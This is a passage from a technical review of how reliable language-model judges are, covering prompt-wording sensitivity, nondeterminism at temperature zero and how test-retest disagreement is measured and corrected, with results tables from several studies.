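| Llama-3-8B | p2 | 19% | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B | p3 | 19% | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves much like the invented judge under prompts A and B. Its F1 is 0.74 under every prompt, while its precision ranges from 0.65 to 0.84 and its recall from 0.66 to 0.85. Anyone who saw only F1 would conclude that the criterion made no difference to this judge. (Some of the answers were Gemma's own, but the pattern is the same without them.)

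Llama-3-8B became so lenient under p2 that it missed almost two thirds of the hallucinations. Its F1 fell from 0.64 under p1 to 0.50, but its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.65 because specificity rose as much as recall fell. Despite the unchanged balanced accuracy, p2 gave a misleading comparison of different models' hallucination rates, because the judge's recall was 0.49 on Gemma's answers, 0.37 on its own and 0.24 on Mistral-7B's. Llama-3-8B therefore flagged 13% of Mistral's answers, the lowest rate of the three, although the human annotator had found hallucinations in 51% of them, the highest rate.

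A quick test would not have caught this. Valjakka and colleagues used six simple cases to check that each judge could follow p2, including a correct answer with a true extra detail. Llama-3-8B got all six right. A trial run needs enough realistic items to measure how often the judge flags them.

The change from p2 to p3 is closer to a rewording, since both prompts are about factual correctness. But Qwen2.5-7B became stricter with p3. Its recall rose by 11 points and its precision fell by 6, while F1 rose by 2 and balanced accuracy didn't change. The two prompts are not equivalent, because p3 includes an instruction to flag any confident, specific claim, even a true one, when the reference is a refusal. The differences between p2 and p3 were not significant for the proprietary GPT-5-mini, and Valjakka and colleagues did not test their significance for the open-weight judges.

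How much the wording matters also depends on the answers being judged. In this dataset, 258 of the 900 answers are cut off because the model reached its length limit. Switching from p1 to p2 raised Gemma's kappa with the human labels from 0.13 to 0.38 on these truncated answers, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 on the complete ones. Nearly all of Gemma's improvement under p2 therefore came from the long, truncated answers, and a test set of short answers might have shown no effect.

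p2 has a different criterion from p1 and also adds a decision tree. To separate the effects of criterion and layout, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of p1 and a short version of p2, and ran all four prompts on GPT-5-mini. Changing only the criterion changed 30–34% of the labels, while changing only the layout changed 10% under p1's criterion and 4% under p2's. The criterion therefore mattered far more for this judge, but they did not run the test on the open-weight judges.

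The same experiment shows that chance can look like an effect of wording. On the answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-5-mini reached a kappa of 0.756 with the original, structured p2 in the main run and 0.811 with the same prompt in this experiment. The short version of p2 also reached 0.756, so the difference between the short and structured versions could be due to chance.

### Swings in F1

*PRIMEAPE*, the benchmark of pairwise verdicts in seven languages, covers more judges but reports only macro-F1. For each pair of responses, the judge chooses A, B or a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Mikhailov and colleagues ran eight open-weight and four proprietary judges under three prompts, P0, P1 and P2, which differ in wording, role description and answer format. These are the English results for the open-weight judges, averaged over the five criteria,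 with the share of valid verdicts in brackets. Invalid verdicts count as errors.

| Judge | P0 | P1 | P2 | Swing in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.3 (100%) | 38.2 (100%) | 39.1 (100%) | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.8 (99%) | 40.5 (99%) | 36.9 (100%) | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.2 (85%) | 20.2 (69%) | 24.4 (98%) | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.2 (99%) | 41.5 (99%) | 40.8 (99%) | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30.4 (71%) | 38.0 (100%) | 37.9 (99%) | 8 |
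| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.5 (43%) | 33.3 (85%) | 34.8 (100%) | 12 |
| Phi-4-mini | 38.4 (99%) | 17.5 (52%) | 29.9 (100%) | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 (99%) | 12.0 (31%) | 9.3 (21%) | 22 |

Averaging over judges makes the prompts look almost equivalent. The mean English score of all 12 judges is 33.2 under P0, 32.2 under P1 and 33.1 under P2, a range of one point, while a single judge's score varies by 7.6 points on average. Gains and losses cancel out in the mean because P0 suits Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B but not Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.1-70B.

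The same happens when averaging over languages. For any one criterion, the mean over all judges and languages differs by at most 2.5 points between the best and worst prompts. For one judge in one language, the average swing is between 5.5 and 9.6 points, depending on the criterion. Someone choosing a prompt for one judge should expect a swing closer to the larger figures.

The largest score changes coincide with invalid outputs. Under P2, Qwen2.5-7B gave a valid English verdict only 21% of the time, so its score of 9.3 is little evidence of how well it judges. But some judges' scores changed a lot even though almost all of their verdicts were valid. Phi-4-mini scored 8.5 points lower under P2 than under P0, with at least 99% valid verdicts under both. Llama-3.3-70B's Hindi score rose from 51.5 under P0 to 60.0 under P1, with at least 98% valid verdicts.

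When ties are allowed, strictness can also mean how large a difference the judge needs to see before it prefers one response. On the French pairs, changing the prompt from P0 to P1 lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 16 points on relevance and 3 on overall quality, where human annotators called a tie on about 5% of pairs. It raised the score by 17 points on naturalness, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety, where annotators called a tie on 89–99%. We would expect this pattern if P1 led the judge to call more ties. The average over the five criteria rose by only 2 points, so it hides most of the change, much as F1 hides a trade between precision and recall. However, the French set has only 103 pairs, and Mikhailov and colleagues do not report how many ties each judge called under each prompt.

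Some of these differences may reflect changes to the criterion. P1 and P2 explain that a tie means equal quality, while P0 does not. P0 also asks which response is "less harmful", whereas P2 asks which is "safer and more appropriate". A response that is rude but harmless could reasonably lose under P2 but tie under P0.

The choice of prompt also affects which judge appears best. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only four of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. In English, Phi-4-mini ranked second of the 12 judges under P0 and eleventh under P1. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) between rankings under different prompts was 0.59. Part of that agreement comes from three small judges that stayed near the bottom, and without them the correlation falls to 0.47.

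Mikhailov and colleagues conclude that the strongest judges are the least sensitive to the prompt. They name two, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4, both proprietary, whose average scores over the seven languages changed by less than one point. Some scores in individual languages changed more, such as Gemini's in Hindi, which varied by 6.3 points. Among the open-weight judges, the average changed by 5.4 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 5.7 for Llama-3.1-70B and 8.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. Low sensitivity to the prompt doesn't prove that a judge is good. In English, Llama-3.1-8B's scores are among the least sensitive in the table, but some of them are also among the lowest.

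All these swings mix the effect of wording with chance, because Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one answer per judge for each prompt and pair. Most of the open-weight judges ran at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.7, so their scores would have varied somewhat even with the same prompt. A swing of 2 points could easily be noise. Phi-4-mini, however, ran at temperature zero, and a swing of 21 points on 1,242 pairs is too large to put down to chance.

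*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested each of its open-weight judges with six prompts. The judges received a sentence and two rewritten versions, one of which added or contradicted something, and had to pick the version that contained the hallucination. Prompts 1 and 2 are nearly identical, except that Prompt 2 begins with a statement that the model is an AI judge specialised in the task.

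That one sentence had very different effects. These are the F1 scores on 119 English examples. For comparison, they include scores for Prompt 3, which leaves out the definition of a hallucination.

| Judge | Prompt 1: definition | Prompt 2: role and definition | Prompt 3: no definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
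| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| GPT-SW3-20B | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

All five judges are instruction-tuned models. The role sentence helped Mixtral-8x22B by 29 points and hardly affected Llama-3-8B, but it made the results much worse for GPT-SW3-20B, a model built mainly for Scandinavian languages. On the Swedish examples, the same sentence led GPT-SW3-20B to give mostly invalid answers, and the same fault would explain its English score. Mixtral-8x22B also gave many invalid answers, often claiming that both versions or neither contained a hallucination. The judges could write at most five tokens, which probably led to more invalid answers, since an answer that began with an explanation would be cut off before the label. With only 119 examples, differences of a few points mean little.

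Removing the definition lowered Llama-3-70B's score by 15 points and raised Mixtral-8x7B's by 5. This may count as a change of criterion, because without a definition each judge has to supply its own.

Across all six prompts, Llama-3-8B ranged from 0.35 to 0.87 and Mixtral-8x7B from 0.76 to 0.86. The 0.87 comes from Prompt 5, which asks which version supports the source sentence, so the labels have to be reversed before scoring. Without Prompt 5, the highest score for Llama-3-8B is 0.60, which still leaves a range of 25 points. Gogoulou and colleagues describe performance as stable across prompts, apart from certain judges. That is fair for Mixtral-8x7B, but Llama-3-8B's scores are hard to call stable.

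### Prompts written by different people

The studies so far each use prompts from a single team. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, collected prompts from many writers, which gives a better idea of how much results might differ between evaluators. They asked 15 researchers and 15 language models to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Each wrote one prompt for a yes/no label, one for a rating from 0 to 3 and one for choosing between two passages, for 90 prompts in total. All the writers followed the same guidelines. Removing the writers whose prompts did not work properly left 72 prompts, half from people and half from models.

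Three judges then applied the prompts at temperature zero to human-labeled passages from two public test collections. Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral-7B are open-weight, and GPT-4o is proprietary. The kappa values below measure agreement with the human yes/no labels, and the standard deviations are the square roots of the published variances.

| Judge | Human-written prompts: mean kappa (standard deviation) | Model-written prompts: mean kappa (standard deviation) |
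|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.17 (0.20) | 0.30 (0.10) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 (0.23) | 0.41 (0.03) |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 (0.31) | 0.43 (0.05) |

With human-written prompts, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean for all three judges. Some prompts probably gave agreement close to chance, while others worked well. Prompts written by models gave better and steadier results, particularly for Mistral-7B. They also resembled each other more in vocabulary, so the steadiness may be due to the similar prompts more than to the judges. An evaluator who generates all the variants with a language model could therefore underestimate how much scores would vary with other people's prompts.

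The variances that Arabzadeh and Clarke report seem to contradict their conclusion that ratings are the most sensitive to the prompt and that yes/no and pairwise judgements are the least. With human-written prompts, the variance for Llama 3.2-3B was 0.041 for yes/no labels and 0.073 for pairwise choices, but only 0.003 for ratings. This low variance doesn't show that ratings are robust, because their average kappa was 0.10 for Llama 3.2-3B and close to zero for Mistral-7B, which leaves little room for a prompt to reduce agreement. They also describe GPT-4o as the most consistent judge, which is true for ratings with either kind of prompt and for pairwise choices with model-written prompts. But Mistral-7B varied less on yes/no labels with model-written prompts, and both open-weight judges varied less than GPT-4o on yes/no labels and pairwise choices with human-written prompts.

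Kappa doesn't show whether the weaker prompts made the judges too strict or too lenient. A kappa near zero could come from a judge that accepted nearly every passage, rejected nearly every passage, or guessed.

### The best prompt depends on the judge

A prompt that works well for one judge may not work for another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* tested this on four open-weight judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B. The judges rated texts from 1 to 5 under nine prompting strategies in 27 languages, producing over a million ratings. The strategies involved much larger changes than paraphrasing, such as adding example ratings, asking for reasoning before the score, assigning a role and writing the instructions in the language of the text.

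In the analysis, the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in ratings and the choice of strategy for 1.2%. The interaction between them, meaning how much a strategy's effect varies by judge, accounted for 5.6%. A strategy's average effect therefore predicts a rating less well than its effect on the particular judge.

Instructions in the language of the text are the clearest case. Compared with plain English instructions, they raised Gemma's average rating by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32 and the two Qwen judges' by 0.20 and 0.10. The average over the four judges rose by only 0.05 points because Gemma's rise and the other judges' falls mostly cancel. The effects in single languages were larger, and Aya's ratings of Yoruba texts fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale.

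Most of the texts were human-written references, so these changes mainly show how strict each judge was with good texts, not how well it recognised bad ones. Gemma was unusually strict under the plain prompt, giving reference answers to questions an average score of 2.29, so the instructions in the other language may have corrected a fault in how it handled that prompt. Translation quality could also have affected the scores, because native speakers checked the translated instructions for only some of the languages.

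One dataset allows a comparison with human ratings, for 12,565 machine translations involving African languages. Gemma's ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings when the instructions were in the language of the text, and 0.42 when the prompt assigned a role. For Aya, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.40. A team using Gemma would have reason to translate its instructions, but doing so would nearly halve the correlation for a team using Aya, compared with assigning a role.

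## How much verdicts change when nothing is changed

When an evaluator runs each prompt variant only once, part of any difference between the variants is due to chance. Running the same prompt again shows how large that part is. Average scores don't measure it well, because a judge can change a fifth of its verdicts between two identical runs while its average moves by only a point. Most of the evidence on repeated runs comes from proprietary judges, but the causes are the same for open-weight judges, and people who run their own judge have more control over those causes.

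### Why a repeat can differ

Above temperature zero, the serving program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a judge gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.4, two runs will disagree on that item with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, they will disagree 9.5% of the time. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the random draws also affect the reasoning, which can lead to a different verdict.

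At temperature zero, the program draws nothing at random, but its answers can still change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, explains why:

1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so additions involve rounding. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4.
2. Because of the rounding, the order of the additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different totals.
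3. A server handles several requests together, as a batch, to make full use of its processor. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, share out the work among the processor's cores. When a batch is small, they may split one long sum among several cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of the additions.
4. The size of the batch depends on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. The user has no control over this on a shared service.

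The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model generates when two have almost the same probability. Every later token depends on that one, so one different word early in a judge's reasoning can lead to a different verdict.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. It therefore rejects the common explanation that answers to the same prompt vary because processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server would also return the same answers if it received exactly the same batches again. Having a server to oneself doesn't guarantee identical batches, because evaluation programs usually send many items at once, and the batches then depend on when each answer finishes.

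In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the standard version of vLLM produced 80 different completions from 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how this affects scores. They gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. None of the models acted as a judge. Three were open-weight (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B), but the team used them through hosted services. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs. When the team ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the results were the same every time. This fits the batching explanation, although they could only speculate about what happened inside the hosted services.

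Differences in the text don't always change the answer. On the accounting questions, with worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B never wrote exactly the same text in all ten runs, but for 70% of the questions its final answer was the same every time. Figures for changed text therefore overstate how many verdicts would change. These include the figures in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which found that repeats at temperature zero gave different outputs in under a tenth of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and about a quarter for the proprietary GPT-4o-mini.

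Atil and colleagues also found that answers were less stable when outputs were longer. A judge that returns only a label should therefore give more repeatable verdicts than one that reasons first.

### Making an open-weight judge repeatable

Someone who serves their own judge has three main options, which they can combine.

Above temperature zero, a fixed seed is meant to make the program draw the same random numbers again. But the arithmetic can still vary, and with ordinary sampling code the draws can also depend on the batch. The open-source serving program SGLang has a deterministic mode that solves both problems. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this mode takes a seed with each request and generates the random numbers from it, so the same input and seed always give the same answer.

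The evaluator can fix the batches by sending items one at a time, or in the same groups and order on every run. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* cites evidence that locally run models give reproducible answers when the seed, batch size and decoding settings are all controlled. Sending one item at a time is simple but slow, because it leaves much of the GPU idle.

**Batch-invariant kernels can make outputs repeatable.** They always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With them, the 1,000 identical requests that had produced 80 different completions produced only one. SGLang has included such kernels since version 0.5.3, and a single launch option turns them on. LMSYS tested them on Qwen3-8B by sending the same prompts 50 times in varying batches. One prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one in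 deterministic mode.

Deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two fastest setups that LMSYS tested, so a one-hour run would take about 80 minutes. Thinking Machines Lab's original version was 61.5% slower than normal. As of September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or guarantee identical results for models split across more than two GPUs. Many large open-weight models fall into one of these groups, so the current version's support is worth checking.

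A different GPU or software version can still change the results, even with the same batches. Evaluators should record both.

A judge on a deterministic server gives the same verdict every time, but if it is nearly evenly split between verdicts on an item, a trivial change to the prompt could still reverse the result. Using a fixed seed also doesn't show how much the verdicts would vary with other seeds. Deterministic mode is useful for finding bugs and letting others reproduce a result, but to learn how stable a judge will be in ordinary use, the evaluator needs to repeat runs under ordinary conditions.

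### Why averages hide changed verdicts

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured test-retest disagreement for GPT-4.1, a proprietary judge. For each of the 500 prompts in the benchmark Arena-Hard v2.0, the judge compared an answer from GPT-4.1 mini with one from o3-mini. It judged each pair in both orders, giving a verdict from −2 to 2 each time. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and counted a positive average as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. All runs used the same model version at temperature zero and took place on one day.

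Three runs with the default prompt gave GPT-4.1 mini similar overall scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. The judge was less stable than these scores suggest, because on average 21.2% of the outcomes changed between one run and another.

The score hardly moved because most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, a net movement of seven. This is about what chance would produce. If each of the 105 outcomes were equally likely to move either way, the typical net movement would be √105, or about ten.

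Adding items makes the average steadier, but it doesn't make individual verdicts steadier. With four times as many items, about four times as many verdicts change, so the share of verdicts that change stays the same. The typical net movement only doubles, so it halves as a share of all items.

Precision and recall can hide changes in the same way. Suppose a judge catches 160 of 200 violations. In a repeat run, it misses 15 of those 160 but catches 15 that it missed before. Recall is 0.80 both times, although 30 verdicts have changed.

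Whether this matters depends on how people use the verdicts. A shift of one point may be harmless when comparing two models, but it can change the ranking on a larger leaderboard. GPT-4.1 mini would have ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models in the three unchanged runs. If people use individual verdicts as training labels or to choose which responses go to a safety reviewer, changing a fifth of them is a serious problem even when the average is stable.

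### Changes concentrate near ties

Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer. Among prompts tied in that run, 43% of outcomes changed between the other runs. The figure was 34% for prompts half a point from a tie, 18% for those one point away, and about 5% for those further away.

A tied prompt becomes a win or a loss if one of its two verdicts shifts by one point. When both verdicts strongly favour the same answer, they have to shift by a total of four points to produce a tie. Most changes were therefore into or out of a tie, and the winner was reversed on only 2% of prompts.

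The same applies to a yes/no judge whose probabilities for the two labels are almost equal. With an open-weight judge, the evaluator can often read these probabilities and identify the doubtful items without repeats. This works best when the judge returns only a label. If it reasons first, the label probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

Test-retest disagreement depends on how many close items the test set contains. Yorke chose two almost evenly matched models, which makes changes easier to see, and warns that the rates would not be typical of models further apart. The scoring rule also adds a little disagreement, because it counts a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. Treating these cases as ties lowers the disagreement from 21.2% to 19.3%.

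### How much changed instructions add

Yorke also ran the judge twice with each of seven other versions of the instructions, so we can compare the changes caused by new instructions with those that happen anyway. The excess in the table is the share of outcomes that differed from those under the default prompt, minus the average test-retest disagreement of the two prompts. "Measuring the effect of wording beyond repeat noise" covers this kind of estimate in detail.

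| Instructions | Test-retest disagreement | Outcomes that differed from the default | Excess | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.2% | – | – | – |
| Default, described as a coding task | 17.7% | 23.3% | 3.8 points | +0.47 |
| Accuracy first | 19.3% | 26.9% | 6.7 points | −0.49 |
| Label only, no reasoning | 5.6% | 41.6% | 28.2 points | −4.09 |
| Accuracy first, label only | 2.0% | 46.6% | 35.0 points | −3.96 |

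Almost a quarter of the outcomes changed with the coding description, but about four fifths of that figure is ordinary test-retest disagreement, which the repeats measure. The description was wrong for the 247 mathematics prompts. On the coding prompts, where it was right, the excess over test-retest disagreement was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 5.0, so the description may have had no effect there.

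The accuracy-first instructions had a clearer effect, which the average score would have hidden, but they changed the criterion by telling the judge to put accuracy above helpfulness. The label-only prompt removed the reasoning and the instructions to write a reference answer and check for errors, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. None of these results therefore estimates the effect of a pure paraphrase. The study also has no human labels for the full set of prompts, so it cannot show which instructions gave better verdicts.

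### Other proprietary judges

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four proprietary judges ten times each at temperature zero. The judges compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed baseline model, with 5,000 comparisons on an earlier version of Arena-Hard and 8,050 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The first two columns of figures give the average share of verdicts that differed between two runs. The last column shows how often two runs disagreed about which five models were best.

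| Judge | Changed verdicts, Arena-Hard | Changed verdicts, AlpacaEval 2 | Different top five, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Incomplete | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 38% |

No model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it in any repeat, and each judge always ranked the same model first. The middle of the ranking was less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed hardly any verdicts, but two models were so close to each other around fifth place that a few changes swapped them. (Its figure is a range because the two tied in three runs.) A low rate of changed verdicts therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, and Gemini's ranking was stable despite a higher rate.

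As in Yorke's study, a minority of items caused most of the disagreement. Gemini changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and any two runs disagreed on about 40% of those. Repeating the run once can therefore give a good estimate of the overall disagreement rate, but it will miss more than half of the unstable items.

These rates may be too low because Ayyagari did not prevent the hosting platform from returning stored answers to repeated requests. Stored answers would make a judge seem more stable than it is. They could also explain part of the gap between judges if the platform returned them more often for some judges than for others.

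Yorke's 21.2% is still far above Ayyagari's highest rate. Yorke suggests that the output format may be the main reason, because the label-only prompts had rates of 2–7%, within Ayyagari's range. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before their verdict, so reasoning alone cannot fully explain the difference. Yorke's default prompt asked for more writing, including the judge's own answer to the question, and each outcome depended on two calls instead of one. The evenly matched models probably raised the rate too.

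*The Coin Flip Judge?* shows that verdicts can vary less at a lower temperature. It had two proprietary judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions. At temperature 1, with 50 trials per question, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. At temperature zero, with ten trials, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

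These figures show how often a verdict differs from the judge's majority verdict, not how often two runs disagree. If a judge chooses one answer in 80% of trials and the other in 20%, 20% of its verdicts differ from the majority, but two runs disagree 32% of the time. The order of the answers also varied randomly between trials, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first one. Some of the disagreement at temperature 1 may therefore come from their order, so it doesn't measure how much verdicts change when nothing is changed.

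### Evidence on open-weight judges

Yorke cites two earlier studies of repeated runs with open-weight judges. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) found no variation at temperature zero when they ran the judges locally, but substantial variation at higher temperatures. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found low agreement between runs with sampling. The verdicts of hosted open-weight judges can vary even at temperature zero, as Qwen3-8B's did in *JudgeSense*.

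*AgentJudgeBench* compared the effects of temperature and prompt format on open-weight judges. The judges scored other models' plans for using software tools, and a program scored the same plans against known correct ones. Qwen3-32B judged about 3,770 plans by Llama-3.3-70B at each of three levels of difficulty. Its average agreement with the program varied by at most 0.6 points across temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Agreement was 4.8 to 6.5 points higher with a structured prompt, which defined each criterion and gave rules for scoring it, than with a free-form prompt.

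A second test of each effect used different models. In the temperature test, GPT-OSS-120B judged plans by Llama-3.1-8B, and its agreement varied by no more than 0.25 points. In the format test, QwQ-32B judged plans by SmolLM3-3B. The structured prompt was better by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but the free-form prompt was better by 0.8 points on hard ones. The effect of format therefore depends on the models and the difficulty of the tasks. Besides having a different layout, the free-form prompt left out the scoring rules and let the judge give any score between 0 and 1.

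*AgentJudgeBench* treats the 0.6 points as an upper limit on run-to-run variation. But that figure comes from comparing averages at different temperatures, not from repeating a run with the same settings, and changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 3,770 plans had a single verdict, either right or wrong. If a fifth of the verdicts changed, that would be 754 changes, with a typical net movement of √754, or about 27 verdicts. The average would move by only about 0.7 points. The small differences between temperatures are therefore compatible with many changed verdicts. *AgentJudgeBench* leaves a study of repeated runs to future work.

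### Repeating every prompt variant

An evaluator should repeat every prompt variant at least once:

1. Run each variant on all the items, then run it again with the same model, hardware, software and settings. Use a new seed if the temperature is above zero.
2. Send the items in a different order the second time, so that they fall into different batches. Check that the evaluation software isn't returning saved answers from the first run.
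3. For each variant, calculate the share of items whose verdict changed. Count a change between a valid verdict and an invalid output as well.
4. Report this share alongside the two scores. For precision and recall, also give the number of changes in each direction among the positive items and among the negative ones.

If the server runs in deterministic mode and the seed is the same, the repeat should match the first run exactly. Any changed verdict then points to a fault in the setup.

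Each prompt variant needs at least one repeat, not just the main prompt, because test-retest disagreement differs between prompts. In Yorke's study it ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% with the same judge and items. Subtracting only the default prompt's disagreement would give the label-only prompt an excess of 20.5 points, while subtracting only the label-only prompt's would give 36.0. Using both repeats gives an estimate of 28.2. "Choosing the number of items, prompts and repeats" explains when more repeats are worthwhile.

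## Measuring the effect of wording beyond repeat noise

Repeating each prompt variant shows how often the judge's results differ when the wording stays the same. Subtracting this rate from the rate at which results differ between variants leaves the part due to wording, as in the excess calculated from Yorke's results above. Two methods from 2026 make this kind of correction, one for pairs of prompts and one for larger sets in which the order of the candidates also varies.

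### Why raw disagreement overstates the prompt effect

Suppose a judge answers YES to an item with probability 0.9 under prompt A and 0.6 under prompt B. Two calls agree if both answers are YES or both are NO, which happens with these probabilities:

- One call under each prompt: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58
- Two calls under A: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
- Two calls under B: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

The two prompts give different verdicts 42% of the time, but repeat runs of the same prompt also differ 33% of the time on average, so wording accounts for only the other 9 percentage points. Agreement is 0.58 between prompts and averages 0.67 within prompts, which makes the effect of wording 0.58 − 0.67 = −0.09. If B had also given YES with probability 0.9, the two prompts' verdicts would still have differed 18% of the time, with no effect of wording.

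This is why both prompts need a repeat. With only A repeated, the estimate would be −0.24. With only B repeated, it would be +0.06, as if rewording had made the judge more consistent.

In general, the effect on one item is −½Σ(p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of a verdict under the two prompts and the sum runs over all possible verdicts. Here that is −½(0.3² + 0.3²) = −0.09. Because the differences are squared, a sizeable shift in probabilities can produce an effect that looks small. The true effect is never positive, so a positive estimate is due to chance. If the judge always gives an item the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated, the average effect is minus the share of items whose verdict changes between prompts.

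A difference in recall between two prompts doesn't need this correction. If the item above is a true positive, its expected recall is 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B, and single runs estimate the 0.3 gap correctly on average. Noise makes that estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, whereas noise always adds to raw disagreement.

### The JudgeSense score

Bellibatlu and colleagues use this corrected difference, which they call ΔJSS, as the main measure in *JudgeSense*. Each judge evaluates each item four times, twice with each of two prompts. The 880 items come from four sets with human labels: 250 statements to check for accuracy, 250 summaries to rate for coherence, 250 pairs of passages to compare for relevance, and 130 pairs of responses to compare for quality. All but one of the 25 judges ran at temperature zero.

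Each task has five prompts, but each item is scored with only two of them. The design can therefore measure the average effect of rewording, but it can't show which prompt is the most stable, because the prompts were used on different items.

These are the average effects, with open-weight and proprietary judges pooled:

| Task | Labels | Judges included | Average effect | Clearly larger than 0.02? |
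|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1–5 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | YES/NO | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A/B | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | A/B | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

On coherence, ratings agreed 18 percentage points less often between two wordings than between two runs with the same wording, partly because a five-point scale leaves more ways for ratings to differ. When Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. It was still the largest of the four, at about 1.3 times the effect on factuality, down from three times. A different cut-off would have given a different figure.

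Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave the same rating under both wordings for 85% of the summaries, but its weighted kappa, which penalises small differences less than large ones, was 0.94. An evaluator who converts ratings to yes/no labels before calculating precision and recall should also measure the prompt effect on those labels, since a change from 4 to 5 may not change the label.

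When a judge can give only two labels, a change in wording can also shift its probabilities without changing its answer. At temperature zero, a judge whose probability of YES drops from 0.95 to 0.55 still answers YES. The small effect on relevance may therefore mean that judges are stable on that task, or that a choice between A and B is too coarse to reveal a change.

### Results for open-weight judges

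The table shows the effect for five open-weight judges, with the share of repeats that agreed in brackets. An asterisk marks results that Bellibatlu and colleagues report but do not interpret, because fewer than 90% of the repeats agreed.

| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.114 (1.00) | −0.332 (1.00) | −0.072 (0.99) | −0.058 (0.98) |
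| Qwen3-8B | −0.060 (0.91) | −0.168* (0.73) | −0.032 (0.91) | −0.065* (0.83) |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.042 (0.93) | −0.204* (0.78) | −0.004 (0.96) | −0.050 (0.91) |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.044 (1.00) | −0.272 (0.98) | −0.036 (0.99) | −0.027 (1.00) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.012 (0.99) | −0.110 (0.96) | −0.040 (0.90) | −0.004 (1.00) |

Llama-3.1-8B's coherence ratings never changed when the same prompt was repeated, but a third of them changed when the prompt was reworded. A test that only repeated one prompt would have missed this variation.

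Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones. On relevance, wording affected the 14B model least of the three. For Gemma-4-31B, the effects of wording on factuality and preference were small enough to be due to chance.

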